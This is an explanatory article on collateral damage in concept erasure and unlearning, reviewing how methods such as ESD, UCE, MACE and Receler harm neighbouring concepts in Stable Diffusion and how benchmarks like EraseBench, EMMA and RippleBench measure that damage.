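# Collateral damage to neighbouring concepts when an AI model is made to avoid one

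## What is done to a model to make it avoid a concept, and what can go wrong nearby?

Developers of image generators and language models often want a finished model to avoid something, such as a living artist's style, nudity, a celebrity's face, or instructions for growing a pathogen. Making a model avoid one subject can also make it worse at others. This unwanted loss of ability is called collateral damage, and it tends to be greatest for the subjects most similar to the one avoided.

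Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, altered Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, so that it would no longer draw the English springer, a breed of spaniel. The edited model stopped producing recognisable springers, but it also got markedly worse at drawing Clumber spaniels, Blenheim spaniels, English setters and Border collies, which the researchers had not meant to remove. It drew garbage trucks and fire engines about as well as before.

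In this example, the English springer is the target, the concept the developers want the model to avoid. The other dogs are neighbours, concepts that resemble the target in meaning or appearance and that the developers want to keep. A garbage truck is an unrelated concept, useful for checking general ability. Changing an image generator so that it no longer produces a target is called concept erasure. The equivalent for a trained language model is called unlearning.

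### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image diffusion model with three parts: a text encoder, a network that removes noise, and a decoder.

The text encoder turns each word of the prompt, or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. Words with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Each word's vector also absorbs information from the words around it, so a concept is not confined to the vector for its own word. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the marker that ends the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy.

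The picture starts as random noise. At each step the second network, called a U-Net after its shape, estimates the noise in the picture, and the model removes some of it. After perhaps fifty steps, this leaves a compressed image, which the decoder expands into pixels. The early steps set the rough outline and the later ones fill in the details. In an example from the MACE paper, a portrait of the actor Paul Walker begins as a vague face that could be anybody's and starts to look like Walker only after a turning point. An edit that disturbs the early steps can therefore spoil images of other people called Paul.

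Text shapes the image through layers called cross-attention. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) sets out their arithmetic. Each layer computes a query vector *q* from each patch of the half-finished image. It also computes a key, *k = W<sub>k</sub>c*, and a value, *v = W<sub>v</sub>c*, from each word's representation *c*, where *W<sub>k</sub>* and *W<sub>v</sub>* are matrices of learned weights. Comparing queries with keys gives an attention map, which records how relevant each word is to each patch. Each patch then receives a blend of the values of its relevant words. This is how the word "spaniel" shapes the part of the image where the dog will be. The same two matrices handle every word of every prompt, so a change to *W<sub>v</sub>* intended for springer spaniels also acts on Clumber spaniels.

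An image model can draw some things even when the prompt doesn't name them. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word, while other layers supplied car-like features in both cases. Editing cross-attention therefore makes avoidance depend on the wording of the prompt, whereas editing the other layers targets the concept's appearance, whatever the user calls it.

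### Knowledge in a language model

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It turns words into vectors and passes them through layers of weight matrices, and training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. Its information about a virus is stored in how certain matrices transform one vector into another, not in a list of facts. Researchers who edit such models often treat a matrix as an associative memory that takes in the vector for a subject and returns a vector for something associated with it. Changing particular neurons or layers can change a single fact, but one matrix holds many associations, and those about a dangerous pathogen are in the same matrix as those about ordinary microbiology.

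### Where developers intervene

The earliest way to intervene is to delete images or documents about the target from the training data before the model learns from them. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that for GLIDE, an early image generator, this meant removing every image with a person in it, which excluded far more than indecent images. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 used a detector to remove explicit images from a collection of about five billion and retrained on the rest, which took about 150,000 hours of processor time. On a standard set of 4,703 risky prompts, the filtered model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Users also complained that its ordinary pictures had got worse. Because retraining takes so much computation,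 it is hard to establish which deletion, if any, was responsible.

The second option is to edit the weights of a finished model, and most of the research on image generators concerns this. Some methods fine-tune the model, which means briefly training it further towards a new goal. Others calculate the new weights in one step by solving an equation. This is called a closed-form edit and can take less than a minute. Both kinds mostly alter the U-Net, especially its cross-attention layers, according to *M-ErasureBench* (2025). Unlearning in language models also changes the weights. For example, RMU scrambles the model's representations of hazardous text, and ELM trains the model to write on the subject as though it knew little about it.

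Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and either steer each denoising step away from the target or check the finished output. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blacked out explicit images, but anybody could switch it off because the code was also public.

Finally, developers commonly teach chat models to refuse by training them further on examples in which a forbidden request is politely declined. This changes the model's weights, but the aim is to change how the model responds, and it can keep its knowledge of the subject.

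Of these approaches, only data filtering keeps the ability from forming, and only to the extent that the filter catches the relevant data. Run-time steering, output filters and refusal training block the use of an ability that is still there. Weight editing is harder to classify. Its developers generally call it removal, but Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that this term covers two different mechanisms. In guidance-based avoidance, the edited model steers away from the target when the prompt names it, and much of the underlying knowledge survives. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the target unlikely under any prompt, so it is harder to recover, but more of the neighbouring concepts may be harmed. The paper places several of the best-known methods closer to avoidance.

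Damage to a neighbouring concept is easier to reverse when the knowledge has been suppressed rather than destroyed. When a chat model declines a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one (over-refusal), the answer is still in the weights, and a more precise refusal policy can let the model give it. If training has destroyed the model's knowledge of a neighbouring concept, such as spaniels, the model may have to learn it again.

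### The basic erasure objective

Many weight-editing methods for images are variations on one formula. In the version that Bui and colleagues give, with the symbols slightly changed and for a single target, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta'} \; \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_r) \rVert^2 \; + \; \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_n) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_n) \rVert^2$$

Here θ are the original weights, which stay fixed, θ′ are the edited weights, and ε is the model's estimate of the noise, given a prompt. The prompt *c<sub>e</sub>* is the target, *c<sub>r</sub>* is the replacement concept, which the edited model should produce when a user asks for the target, and *c<sub>n</sub>* is a neutral prompt such as "a photo" or an empty one.

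The first term measures how far the edited model's response to the target is from the original model's response to the replacement. It is zero when the edited model responds to a request for an English springer exactly as the original model responded to, for example, an empty prompt. The second term measures how far the edited model has drifted from the original on the neutral prompt, which discourages solutions that work by damaging the model as a whole. Training adjusts θ′ until the sum is small. In many methods *c<sub>r</sub>* and *c<sub>n</sub>* are the same prompt.

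Neither term measures the effect on neighbouring concepts. An edit that turns every spaniel into a nondescript photograph scores as well as one that removes only springer spaniels, provided that both leave the model's response to the neutral prompt unchanged. The effect on Clumber spaniels depends on how the model's shared weights link its treatment of the two breeds. Many methods add a term for a retain set, a collection of examples that the model should treat as it did before the edit. This helps the concepts in the set, but a set of everyday prompts may contain nothing that looks like a spaniel.

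### Nine image methods from 2022 to 2024

Studies of collateral damage keep returning to the same group of older methods.

- SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) works at run time, as Chen and colleagues describe it, and pushes the noise estimate at each step away from unsafe content.
- ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, fine-tunes the model to move away from the target, with the original model's own noise estimates as the teacher.
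- Concept Ablation, from Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, overwrites the target with a broader concept, so that a request for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat yields some cat or other.
- UCE, the Unified Concept Editing of Gandikota and colleagues, recalculates the cross-attention matrices in closed form so that the target's words act like those of a replacement while a chosen list of concepts keeps its old treatment.
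- SPM, from Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, leaves the original weights untouched and adds a very small module that acts more strongly the closer a prompt comes to the target.
- Receler, from Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, puts a small eraser after each cross-attention layer, trains it against wordings designed to bring the target back, and penalises it for altering parts of the picture where the target is absent.
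- SalUn first finds the weights most sensitive to images of the target and then retrains those weights to link the target's name with safe images.
- MACE, from Lu and colleagues, combines a closed-form edit with a small trained module for each target and merges the modules, which lets it erase up to 100 concepts together.
- AdvUnlearn, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, trains the text encoder, instead of the U-Net, against hostile prompts and uses a retain set of ordinary prompts to protect image quality.

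Many newer image generators use a transformer, the architecture behind language models, in place of the U-Net. UCE can be applied to any model with linear cross-attention projections, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), but MACE does not suit autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece. *Mosaic* (2026) had to adapt MACE to try it on a transformer-based diffusion model. Much of this work relies on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and damage figures from that model are therefore better evidence of how the damage arises than of its size in a current product.

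### Losses that belong to the aim

Erasing a concept should also remove some of the concepts near it. If a model no longer draws cats but still draws kittens, the erasure has failed. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, hold that erasing "cat" should also remove "kitten" and "tabby" but leave tigers and cheetahs alone. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, derive the same distinction from a tree of concepts. Erasing a concept should remove everything below it on the tree and nothing else, so erasing "vehicle" should also remove cars and red cars, but erasing "car" should not affect buses. The same applies to parts, since a model without nudity should not show exposed body parts under some other description.

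An edit can remove too little of the target concept, and it can also affect neighbouring concepts. In tests by Saha and colleagues, models could still generate members of a broad category after it was erased, in more than 80% of cases across six categories. Erasing a concept as narrow as "red car" also affected red buses.

Older definitions of success barely accounted for neighbouring concepts. The MACE paper defines success as removing the target and its synonyms while preserving semantically unrelated concepts. This leaves out "tiger" when the target is "cat", because a tiger is neither a synonym for a cat nor unrelated to one. During training, SPM protects a concept less the closer its vector is to the target's. That is sensible for "kitten", which should be affected, but cosine similarity alone cannot distinguish a synonym from a neighbour, so "tiger" also gets less protection if its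 vector is close to that of "cat".

The border between a concept and its neighbours isn't always obvious to people either. For a separate test, Bui and colleagues compiled synonyms for their targets and kept a synonym if a classifier usually ranked the target among its top five guesses for the unedited model's images of that synonym. "Chapel" and "cathedral" passed as synonyms for "church", although the same work elsewhere treats "monastery" as a neighbour. The synonyms for English springer included the Welsh springer spaniel and the English cocker spaniel, which are separate breeds. Under that scoring, a good picture of a cocker spaniel will often count as a failure to erase the springer, while a bad picture of a Clumber spaniel counts as collateral damage. A dog breeder would draw the border elsewhere, but researchers have to draw it somewhere before they can measure collateral damage.

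## How is damage to neighbouring concepts measured?

Measuring collateral damage requires four decisions: which concepts count as neighbours, how far each is from the target, what counts as success when the model attempts one, and how to combine the results. Research groups make these decisions differently, and the same edited model can appear to have little collateral damage under one set of choices and a lot under another.

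### Choosing the neighbours

The most direct way is to list each target concept's neighbours. To build their benchmark, EraseBench, Amara and colleagues asked a language model for four concepts similar to each target, drew on the category tree of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and had people check the suggestions. The benchmark covers objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles, members of one category (goldfish and guppy) and pairs that people mention together (needle and thread). A list can include pairs like needle and thread, which no measure of resemblance would find. It can also contain errors. The published list gives the violin as a neighbour of the emerald, presumably by mistake.

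Choosing neighbours from a hierarchy leaves less to judgement. Saha and colleagues took 79 everyday objects from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and sorted them into 11 categories. They then combined each object with sizes, colours and materials to make 64 prompts per object. The hierarchy determines in advance which concepts should disappear and which should stay. But Wei, Nakashima and Garcia point out in *EMMA* (2025) that hierarchies exist only for some subjects. Hierarchies also group things by kind, which may not match how the things look. For example, COCO lists the teddy bear under indoor objects, with vases and scissors, and the bear under animals.

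*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) takes its test words from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. For Van Gogh these include Manet and Renoir, but also Darwin and Woolf, who were not painters. For Taylor Swift they include "Prince", which could mean a king's son or another pop star. If pictures of "Prince" get worse after Taylor Swift is erased, it is unclear which of the two concepts the edit has damaged.

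Other methods measure resemblance from the model's own images. To build NetFive, the set of 25 concepts that includes the spaniels, Bui and colleagues generated 500 images of an English springer with the unedited model and recorded a classifier's ten most likely labels for each. "Clumber spaniel" was among the ten for 315 images and "Border collie" for 39. Neighbours are closer in some groups than in others, however. The projector, the most distant neighbour of the cassette player, appeared among the labels for only 9 of 500 images.

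Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, compare pictures without using labels. Their procedure, Concept Neighborhood, is part of an erasure method called FADE. It generates a set of images for every candidate concept, passes them through an image encoder that turns each into a vector, and averages the vectors for each concept. It then computes the cosine similarity between the average for the target, *c<sub>e</sub>*, and the average for each candidate, *c*:

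$$L(c_e, c) = \frac{\langle \bar{f}^{\,c_e}, \bar{f}^{\,c} \rangle}{\lVert \bar{f}^{\,c_e} \rVert \, \lVert \bar{f}^{\,c} \rVert}$$

The five candidates with the highest similarity become the neighbours. This method needs no hierarchy, but it always returns five concepts, even if fewer than five are close, and they can only come from the supplied list. Averaging also handles double meanings badly. If half the pictures for "crane" show a bird and half show a machine, the average vector lies between the two and may be close to neither. FADE trains on the same five neighbours that its main test uses, which gives it an advantage over methods that weren't trained on them. Thakral and colleagues therefore also tested it on 95 further neighbours, and accuracy stayed above 75%.

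### Neighbours from Wikipedia

Language models cover far more subjects than anyone could list, so *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for neighbouring concepts. It started with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 named the topic of each question, which produced 584 distinct topics. A retrieval system represented every English Wikipedia article as a vector and used these vectors to find the 1,000 articles most similar to each topic. Claude then extracted five to ten facts from each article and wrote five questions about them, each with four possible answers. The resulting test has 352,961 different questions, sorted by their distance from the dangerous topics.

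For influenza B virus, the first ten articles the search returns are about close relatives such as influenza A. Rhinovirus appears between ranks 50 and 100, and herd immunity between 250 and 500. Beyond rank 500, the results include articles such as lists of films.

Rank is easy to interpret, but it depends on how many articles Wikipedia has on a subject. The 400th-nearest article to influenza may still be closely related to it, whereas the 50th-nearest to the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be unrelated. Rinberg and colleagues use cosine similarity as their main measure of distance because a given value means roughly the same thing for every topic. Neither measure distinguishes between different senses of a word. The nearest article to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about a music album of that name, and the article on blood oranges is sixth.

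### From a single drop to a ripple curve

The basic measurement is a subtraction. Bui and colleagues write *G*<sub>0</sub>(*c<sub>j</sub>*) for the share of pictures of concept *c<sub>j</sub>* that the original model gets right, and *G<sub>c<sub>e</sub></sub>*(*c<sub>j</sub>*) for the share after the erasure of *c<sub>e</sub>*. The damage is the drop:

$$\Delta(c_e, c_j) = G_0(c_j) - G_{c_e}(c_j)$$

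Erasing the concept of springers may damage the concept of setters more than the reverse. Symmetrical measures of distance, such as cosine similarity, cannot capture this difference because they give the same value in either order.

Rinberg and colleagues define the same quantity for any kind of model and any measure of ability *U*. They call it the knowledge-delta, where θ is the original model and θ′ the edited one:

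$$\Delta_U(\theta, \theta')(c) = U(\theta, c) - U(\theta', c)$$

They then average it over all the concepts *c′* in a collection *K* that lie at the same distance *x* from the target *c*. The result is the ripple effect at that distance:

$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c' \sim K \,\mid\, d(c, c') = x} \; \Delta_U(\theta, \theta')(c')$$

Suppose the original model correctly answers 70% of questions at a given distance from anthrax, and the edited model correctly answers 58%. The ripple effect at that distance is 12 percentage points. Plotting this drop at every distance gives a ripple curve. A developer who wants to remove dangerous biology would want the curve to be high near the target and fall quickly to zero, but how quickly it needs to fall depends on how much surrounding knowledge the developer is willing to give up.

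Some of the damage that RippleBench's curves show far from one target may be damage close to another. The unlearning methods try to remove the whole dangerous field, so all 584 topics are in effect targets at once. An article far from anthrax may be right beside another target, and Rinberg and colleagues count it at both distances. The average question is counted at nearly eight distances. Counting each article only at its smallest distance would avoid this problem. Rinberg and colleagues mention that option but did not use it, for the sake of simplicity.

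Four experiments tested whether the automated steps make sense to people. In total, 61 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk gave more than 5,200 responses.

- Shown a topic and two candidate neighbours, workers picked the one that the system ranked closer 85% to 97% of the time when one was in the first ten and the other was distant. When both were distant, they did no better than chance.
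- Workers answered 71% to 76% of the generated questions correctly when they could see the extracted facts, and 46% to 48% when they could not. The gap was about the same at every distance.
- They matched an article to its topic, out of four similar ones, 85% to 90% of the time.
- They traced a question back to its original topic 85% to 100% of the time, by majority vote.

These results support comparing broad bands of distance, but not adjacent ranks. The second experiment also makes it unlikely that a curve changes with distance only because the questions get harder or easier. However, the workers were not biologists, so they saw only questions that a language model had classed as easy, along with a parallel set on school subjects. There was no comparable check of the specialist virology questions, which are closest to the benchmark's purpose.

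### Deciding whether a neighbour survived

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, a generated picture needs a judge, which is usually another model. Bui and colleagues used a photograph classifier and counted a picture as a success if the concept was among the classifier's top five labels. By that rule, the unedited model draws a cassette player correctly 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% if only the top label counts. The lenient rule is useful for dog breeds, which classifiers easily confuse, but it can also miss damage. A picture that has lost whatever distinguishes a Clumber spaniel from other spaniels may still have "Clumber spaniel" among its top five labels.

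Another common judge is CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Other judges are vision models that can answer questions such as "Is there a bus in the image?" Saha and colleagues gave the same pictures to CLIP and three other models, and for each erasure method the four accuracy figures were within three points of one another. This agreement is reassuring, but models trained on similar photographs may make similar mistakes.

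The supplement to *EMMA* measures how far classifiers' labels for the objects in generated pictures overlap with labels made by hand, where 1 is a perfect match. The classifier that did best on edited models scored 0.97 on pictures from the original Stable Diffusion but 0.68 on pictures from the edited models. CLIP fell from 0.97 to 0.51. The comparison is not quite even, because the edited models also received indirect descriptions of the objects. In addition, all the prompts asked for the erased concept, not its neighbours. Even so, a classifier that works well before an edit may work less well afterwards, and some of its errors will look like damage.

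Thakral and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by training their classifiers further on 1,000 generated images of each breed, flower or bird. They also asked 40 people to judge a sample. According to the classifiers, FADE had removed the target from almost every picture, but the people scored it only 52% for removal. They scored it 70% for the neighbours, compared with about 90% or more from the classifiers. The participants had seen real examples beforehand, but few people can reliably tell a black tern from similar birds, so the gap doesn't show that the classifiers were wrong. Still, a user may not be satisfied with a method that has a classifier accuracy of 95%.

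Recognition is also a poor measure of image quality, since a tiger with misplaced legs is still recognisable. Amara and colleagues therefore added a model trained on human ratings of distortions. When they used UCE, the closed-form editing method, to erase "cat", the score for freedom from distortions fell from about 88 to 72 out of 100. On average across all their object targets, however, UCE barely changed how often CLIP recognised the neighbours.

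### Combining removal and damage in one number

A model that has not changed at all has perfect neighbours, and a model that produces only noise has removed its target perfectly. Researchers therefore often combine removal and neighbour accuracy, and they generally use the harmonic mean because it punishes imbalance. The Erasing-Retention Balance score (ERB) of Thakral and colleagues is

$$\text{ERB} = \frac{2 \, A_{\text{er}} \, \hat{A}_{\text{adj}}}{A_{\text{er}} + \hat{A}_{\text{adj}} + \eta}$$

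where *A*<sub>er</sub> is the percentage of target images in which the classifier no longer finds the target, *Â*<sub>adj</sub> is the average neighbour accuracy, and η is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. When ESD, one of the older fine-tuning methods, erased the Welsh springer spaniel, it removed the target from 100% of images but left neighbour accuracy at 20%. The ERB score is 2 × 100 × 20 / 120, or about 33. A plain average would be 60, which sounds like a moderate success.

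But the score would also be 33 if the method had removed the target from 20% of images and kept every neighbour intact. The neighbour figure is also an average, and in this case three of the five neighbouring breeds had fallen to zero while the Sussex spaniel was still at about 61%.

EraseBench combines three quantities: how often CLIP still recognises the target, how often it recognises synonyms and subtypes, and how often it recognises the neighbours. The first two should be low, so the calculation subtracts them from 100. For UCE on visually similar objects, Amara and colleagues report 41.8% for the target, 68.3% for synonyms and 82.7% for neighbours. The three numbers to combine are therefore 58.2, 31.7 and 82.7:

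$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{58.2} + \frac{1}{31.7} + \frac{1}{82.7}} \approx 49$$

UCE's combined score of 49 is low because it erased too little, especially under other names. Its score on neighbouring concepts hardly changed from the original model's 85.0%. Receler has a much better combined score of about 78, but its score on neighbours fell to 65.4%. Choosing between the two by combined score would therefore mean picking the one that does more collateral damage. That may be the right choice for a developer who cares mostly about thorough removal, but the trade-off isn't visible in the combined score.

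Neither formula accounts for the model's accuracy before the edit. A neighbour accuracy of 65% is a serious drop from 95% but a small one from 69%, so reporting the drop separately is more informative than either combined score.

### Why general scores can stay flat

For years, many papers on erasure checked for side effects with scores meant for the whole model. The most common for image models is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It uses an image-recognition network to compare the overall statistics of a set of generated pictures with those of a set of real ones. A lower score means the two sets are more alike. FID doesn't measure whether any particular picture matches its prompt.

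EMMA, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, tests both kinds of measure on the same models. It covers 206 concepts in five areas: objects, celebrities, art styles, unsafe content and company logos. For each target, Wei and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the five most similar concepts in the same area, and picked another 10 or 15 at random. For unsafe content, they used harmless concepts from outside the area. The table gives their results for art styles.

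| Model | Random artists recognised | Similar artists recognised | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 111.1 |
| After Concept Ablation | 39.5% | 27.7% | 94.0 |
| After ESD | 31.3% | 20.0% | 86.4 |
| After UCE | 39.7% | 30.2% | 99.2 |
| After MACE | 62.4% | 58.1% | 91.9 |

All four methods damaged the model's output for similar artists, yet all four improved the FID. ESD had the best FID and did the most damage to similar artists. The FID probably improved because the real pictures in the comparison were 40,504 everyday photographs from COCO. If an edited model responds to a request for a Renoir with an ordinary photograph, its output is closer to COCO and the FID improves.

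The random concepts are the more important addition, because they separate damage due to resemblance from a general decline. The original model drew random and similar objects almost equally well, at 94.4% and 94.5%. After MACE had erased an object, the figures were 91.6% and 79.4%, so most of the loss was specific to the neighbours. By contrast, Forget-Me-Not, which trains the model to ignore the target's name, did more harm to random objects than to similar ones. For celebrities, MACE raised recognition of both groups above the original level, so these figures also reflect changes in the model's pictures other than damage.

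Two other general scores can miss damage to neighbours because few of their test items involve them. The CLIP score on COCO measures the average match between captions and pictures over thousands of everyday scenes, few of which contain anything as specific as a Clumber spaniel. MMLU, the usual check for language models, is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. Suppose that 1% of the questions in such a test concern the neighbours and that an edit lowers the model's accuracy on them by 40 percentage points. The overall score falls by only 0.4 points, which is easy to dismiss as noise. Rinberg and colleagues note that earlier tests of the same eight unlearning methods with MMLU had found only minimal losses, whereas all eight showed clear drops near the target on RippleBench.

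### Weak starting points, small samples and guesses

Models draw some concepts unreliably even before anyone edits them. In NetFive, the original model succeeded with the oboe and the bell cote, a small shelter for church bells, only about 60% to 80% of the time, against nearly 100% for most of the others. Both got worse whichever concept Bui and colleagues erased, even when it resembled neither. Counting such cases as neighbour damage would exaggerate how far the damage spreads, so researchers usually leave these concepts out. Amara and colleagues dropped concepts that models consistently struggled to draw, and Thakral and colleagues excluded the cassette player from most of their Imagenette averages. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the benchmarks then mostly test concepts the model already draws well. If weakly learned concepts are generally the easiest to damage, as the oboe suggests,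 published figures understate the damage to them.

Results also vary by chance because each image starts from different random noise. NetFive uses 500 images per concept, EMMA 30 per prompt, EraseBench 10 per prompt and the benchmark of Saha and colleagues 4 per prompt. If a model truly succeeds 80% of the time, the typical sampling error is about 2 percentage points with 500 independent images, 7 with 30, 13 with 10 and 20 with 4. Ten images are therefore far too few to show that one particular neighbour lost 15 points. Averages over thousands of prompts vary much less, and Saha and colleagues also reduced chance variation by starting the original and edited models from the same random noise.

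Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, because a model with no knowledge still gets some answers right. With four options and a balanced answer key, blind guessing scores 25%. A fall from 70% to 55% is therefore more serious than it seems, because the model's margin above chance has shrunk by a third, from 45 points to 30.

In RippleBench's answer key, C is correct for 44.1% of the questions and A for only 10.2%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this imbalance does not affect the ripple curves, because the original and edited models answer the same questions. That holds if the edit does not change how the model guesses. But a model that lost all knowledge of a subject would score about 44% if it always guessed C and about 10% if it always guessed A. Shuffling the order of the answers would remove this difference.

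## How far does erasing an object spread in an image model?

The English springer example comes from a larger experiment, in which Bui and colleagues erased concepts one at a time and measured the effect of each erasure on all 25 concepts in NetFive. They used an empty prompt as the replacement concept. The 25 concepts fall into five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings, and equipment such as loudspeakers and typewriter keyboards. The researchers arranged the drops in a grid, with a row for each erased concept and a column for each tested concept.

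As with the springer, most of the large drops were within the erased concept's own group. The researchers also erased Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns and nudity, none of which belongs to NetFive, and nearly all of the 25 concepts changed little. They call this pattern locality, and it held whichever replacement concept they chose.

The damage was also asymmetric, so a developer who knows how much erasing churches harms monasteries cannot infer how much erasing monasteries would harm churches.

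The exceptions to the local pattern were the bell cote and the oboe, the two weakly learned concepts that every erasure harmed. When Bui and colleagues repeated the experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two fragile concepts were the bell cote and the projector. This suggests that fragility depends much more on how well a model has learned a concept than on the concept itself. The oboe's fragility may also explain some of the asymmetry, since erasing the trombone would harm the oboe even if the model represented the two quite separately.

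NetFive contains five dog breeds and a fire engine, but nothing in between, such as wolves, cats or horses. It therefore shows that the damage fades somewhere between a Border collie and a garbage truck, but not where.

### Close relatives and dissimilar objects

Thakral and colleagues tested the older erasure methods at both ends of this range, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. At the near end, they erased three dog breeds, three flowers and three birds, and measured accuracy on the five nearest neighbours of each. At the far end, they used Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with little in common, such as church, golf ball and tench (a freshwater fish). The table gives the lowest and highest result for each method.

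| Method | Breeds and species: target removed | Breeds and species: neighbours recognised | Imagenette: other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100% | 4–48% | 61–73% |
| Receler | 100% | 0.1–6% | 65–77% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 63–100% | 0.2–7% | 21–66% |
| UCE | 98–100% | 32–61% | not tested |
| Concept Ablation | 27–79% | 54–84% | 79–87% |
| SPM | 34–99% | 62–95% | 77–87% |

The range for Receler on Imagenette leaves out one result: after it erased the tench, accuracy on the other classes was apparently 7.66%. This is probably a misprint. Receler's combined score for removing the tench and keeping similar fish was about 56, which would require it to have kept far more than 8% of those fish, and it would be strange for an edit to spare similar fish but damage unrelated classes such as churches.

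Receler shows the sharpest contrast between damage to neighbouring concepts and damage to dissimilar ones. It wiped out almost every neighbouring breed, flower and bird, but usually kept about two-thirds or more of the pictures of dissimilar objects. ESD harmed the neighbours less and the dissimilar classes about as much.

Both methods reduced accuracy on the dissimilar classes. The unedited model scored 86% to 91% on them, and ESD lowered those scores by 14 to 28 percentage points. When ESD erased the English springer, a breed also used in NetFive, accuracy on the other Imagenette classes fell from 86% to 69%. Bui and colleagues had found hardly any change in distant concepts, and differences in scoring probably explain part of the disagreement. Under their lenient top-five rule, the unedited model almost always drew a cassette player correctly, but on Imagenette it scored 25% for the same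 object. The Imagenette test was evidently much stricter and would have detected milder damage.

Concept Ablation and SPM often left the neighbours intact because they left the target intact too, which makes them seem much safer in the table. SPM kept 95% accuracy on the Pomeranian's neighbours but removed the Pomeranian itself from only 34% of pictures. When it removed the German shepherd from 99% of pictures, accuracy on that breed's neighbours was 71%. On Imagenette, Concept Ablation left almost every golf ball recognisable. Even where these two methods preserved a neighbour's general shape, they often got details wrong, such as the colours of a Brittany spaniel or a cardinal.

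Thakral and colleagues also plotted neighbour accuracy against CLIP similarity to the target, counting only edits that had largely removed the target. ESD and Forget-Me-Not began to degrade at a similarity of 78% and Receler failed at 80%, while SPM held up until about 90%. These thresholds are rough, and elsewhere the paper says that most methods start to decline at about 70%. A CLIP similarity of 78% also does not mean that two concepts share 78% of their features. The order of the methods is more informative. A neighbour at 85% would probably survive an SPM edit but not a Receler edit, so how far the damage spreads depends on the method as well as the target.

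### Look-alikes, siblings and pairs

EraseBench, a benchmark by Amara and colleagues, can be used to compare resemblance with other ways concepts are related. Apart from artists, it has ten targets with look-alikes, eight with neighbours from the same category, and ten that belong to familiar pairs. The paper calls the same-category relation "subset-superset", but most of these targets and neighbours are siblings, such as latte and espresso or lemon and lime, rather than broader and narrower concepts.

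The researchers used five methods to erase each target from Stable Diffusion 1.4, again with an empty prompt as the replacement. They wrote more than ten prompts for each concept, from "an image of a tiger" to a description of a tiger on a rocky outcrop under a blue sky. The table covers three of the methods and gives the share of neighbours that CLIP recognised.

| Model | Look-alikes | Siblings | Pairs |
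|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.0% | 92.1% | 88.5% |
| After MACE | 66.4% | 66.9% | 70.7% |
| After AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 60.1% | 64.6% |
| After Receler | 65.4% | 36.7% | 57.5% |

Siblings lost the most under all three methods. With Receler, they lost 55 points, compared with 20 for look-alikes. ESD scored 65.9% on look-alikes and 70.6% on pairs, close to MACE. UCE lowered each by only about two points.

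The losses among pairs are harder to explain by appearance, since a key does not look much like a lock. Erasing "lock" reduced CLIP's recognition of keys from 98% to 83% with UCE, 72% with AdvUnlearn, 59% with ESD, 50% with MACE and 30% with Receler. Depending on the method, erasing "sun" reduced recognition of the moon from 73% to between 36% and 70%, and erasing "cup" reduced recognition of the saucer from 87% to between 68% and 80%. A concept's neighbours in the model therefore seem to include things that people photograph and mention with it, and a developer who checks only look-alikes would miss the damage to them.

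Damage to individual concepts can also be uneven within a neighbourhood. When Receler erased "cat", recognition of tigers fell from 100% to 27% and of lynxes from 94% to 12%. Recognition of tigers stayed at 86% or above with the other four methods. The unrelated concepts, hot-air balloons and houses, stayed at 100% with all five. Erasing "ukulele" harmed recognition of the acoustic guitar more than the violin under every method, as expected if damage falls with distance from the erased concept.

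UCE did the least damage on average, but it still damaged some neighbouring concepts badly. When it erased "goat", sheep fell from 99% to 37%, while bighorn sheep barely changed. AdvUnlearn had nearly the opposite effect on the goat's relatives. It left sheep at 95% but cut the ibex, a wild goat that the original model already drew badly, from 46% to 14%. A developer would choose a different method to protect sheep than to protect ibexes, and the averages wouldn't help with either choice.

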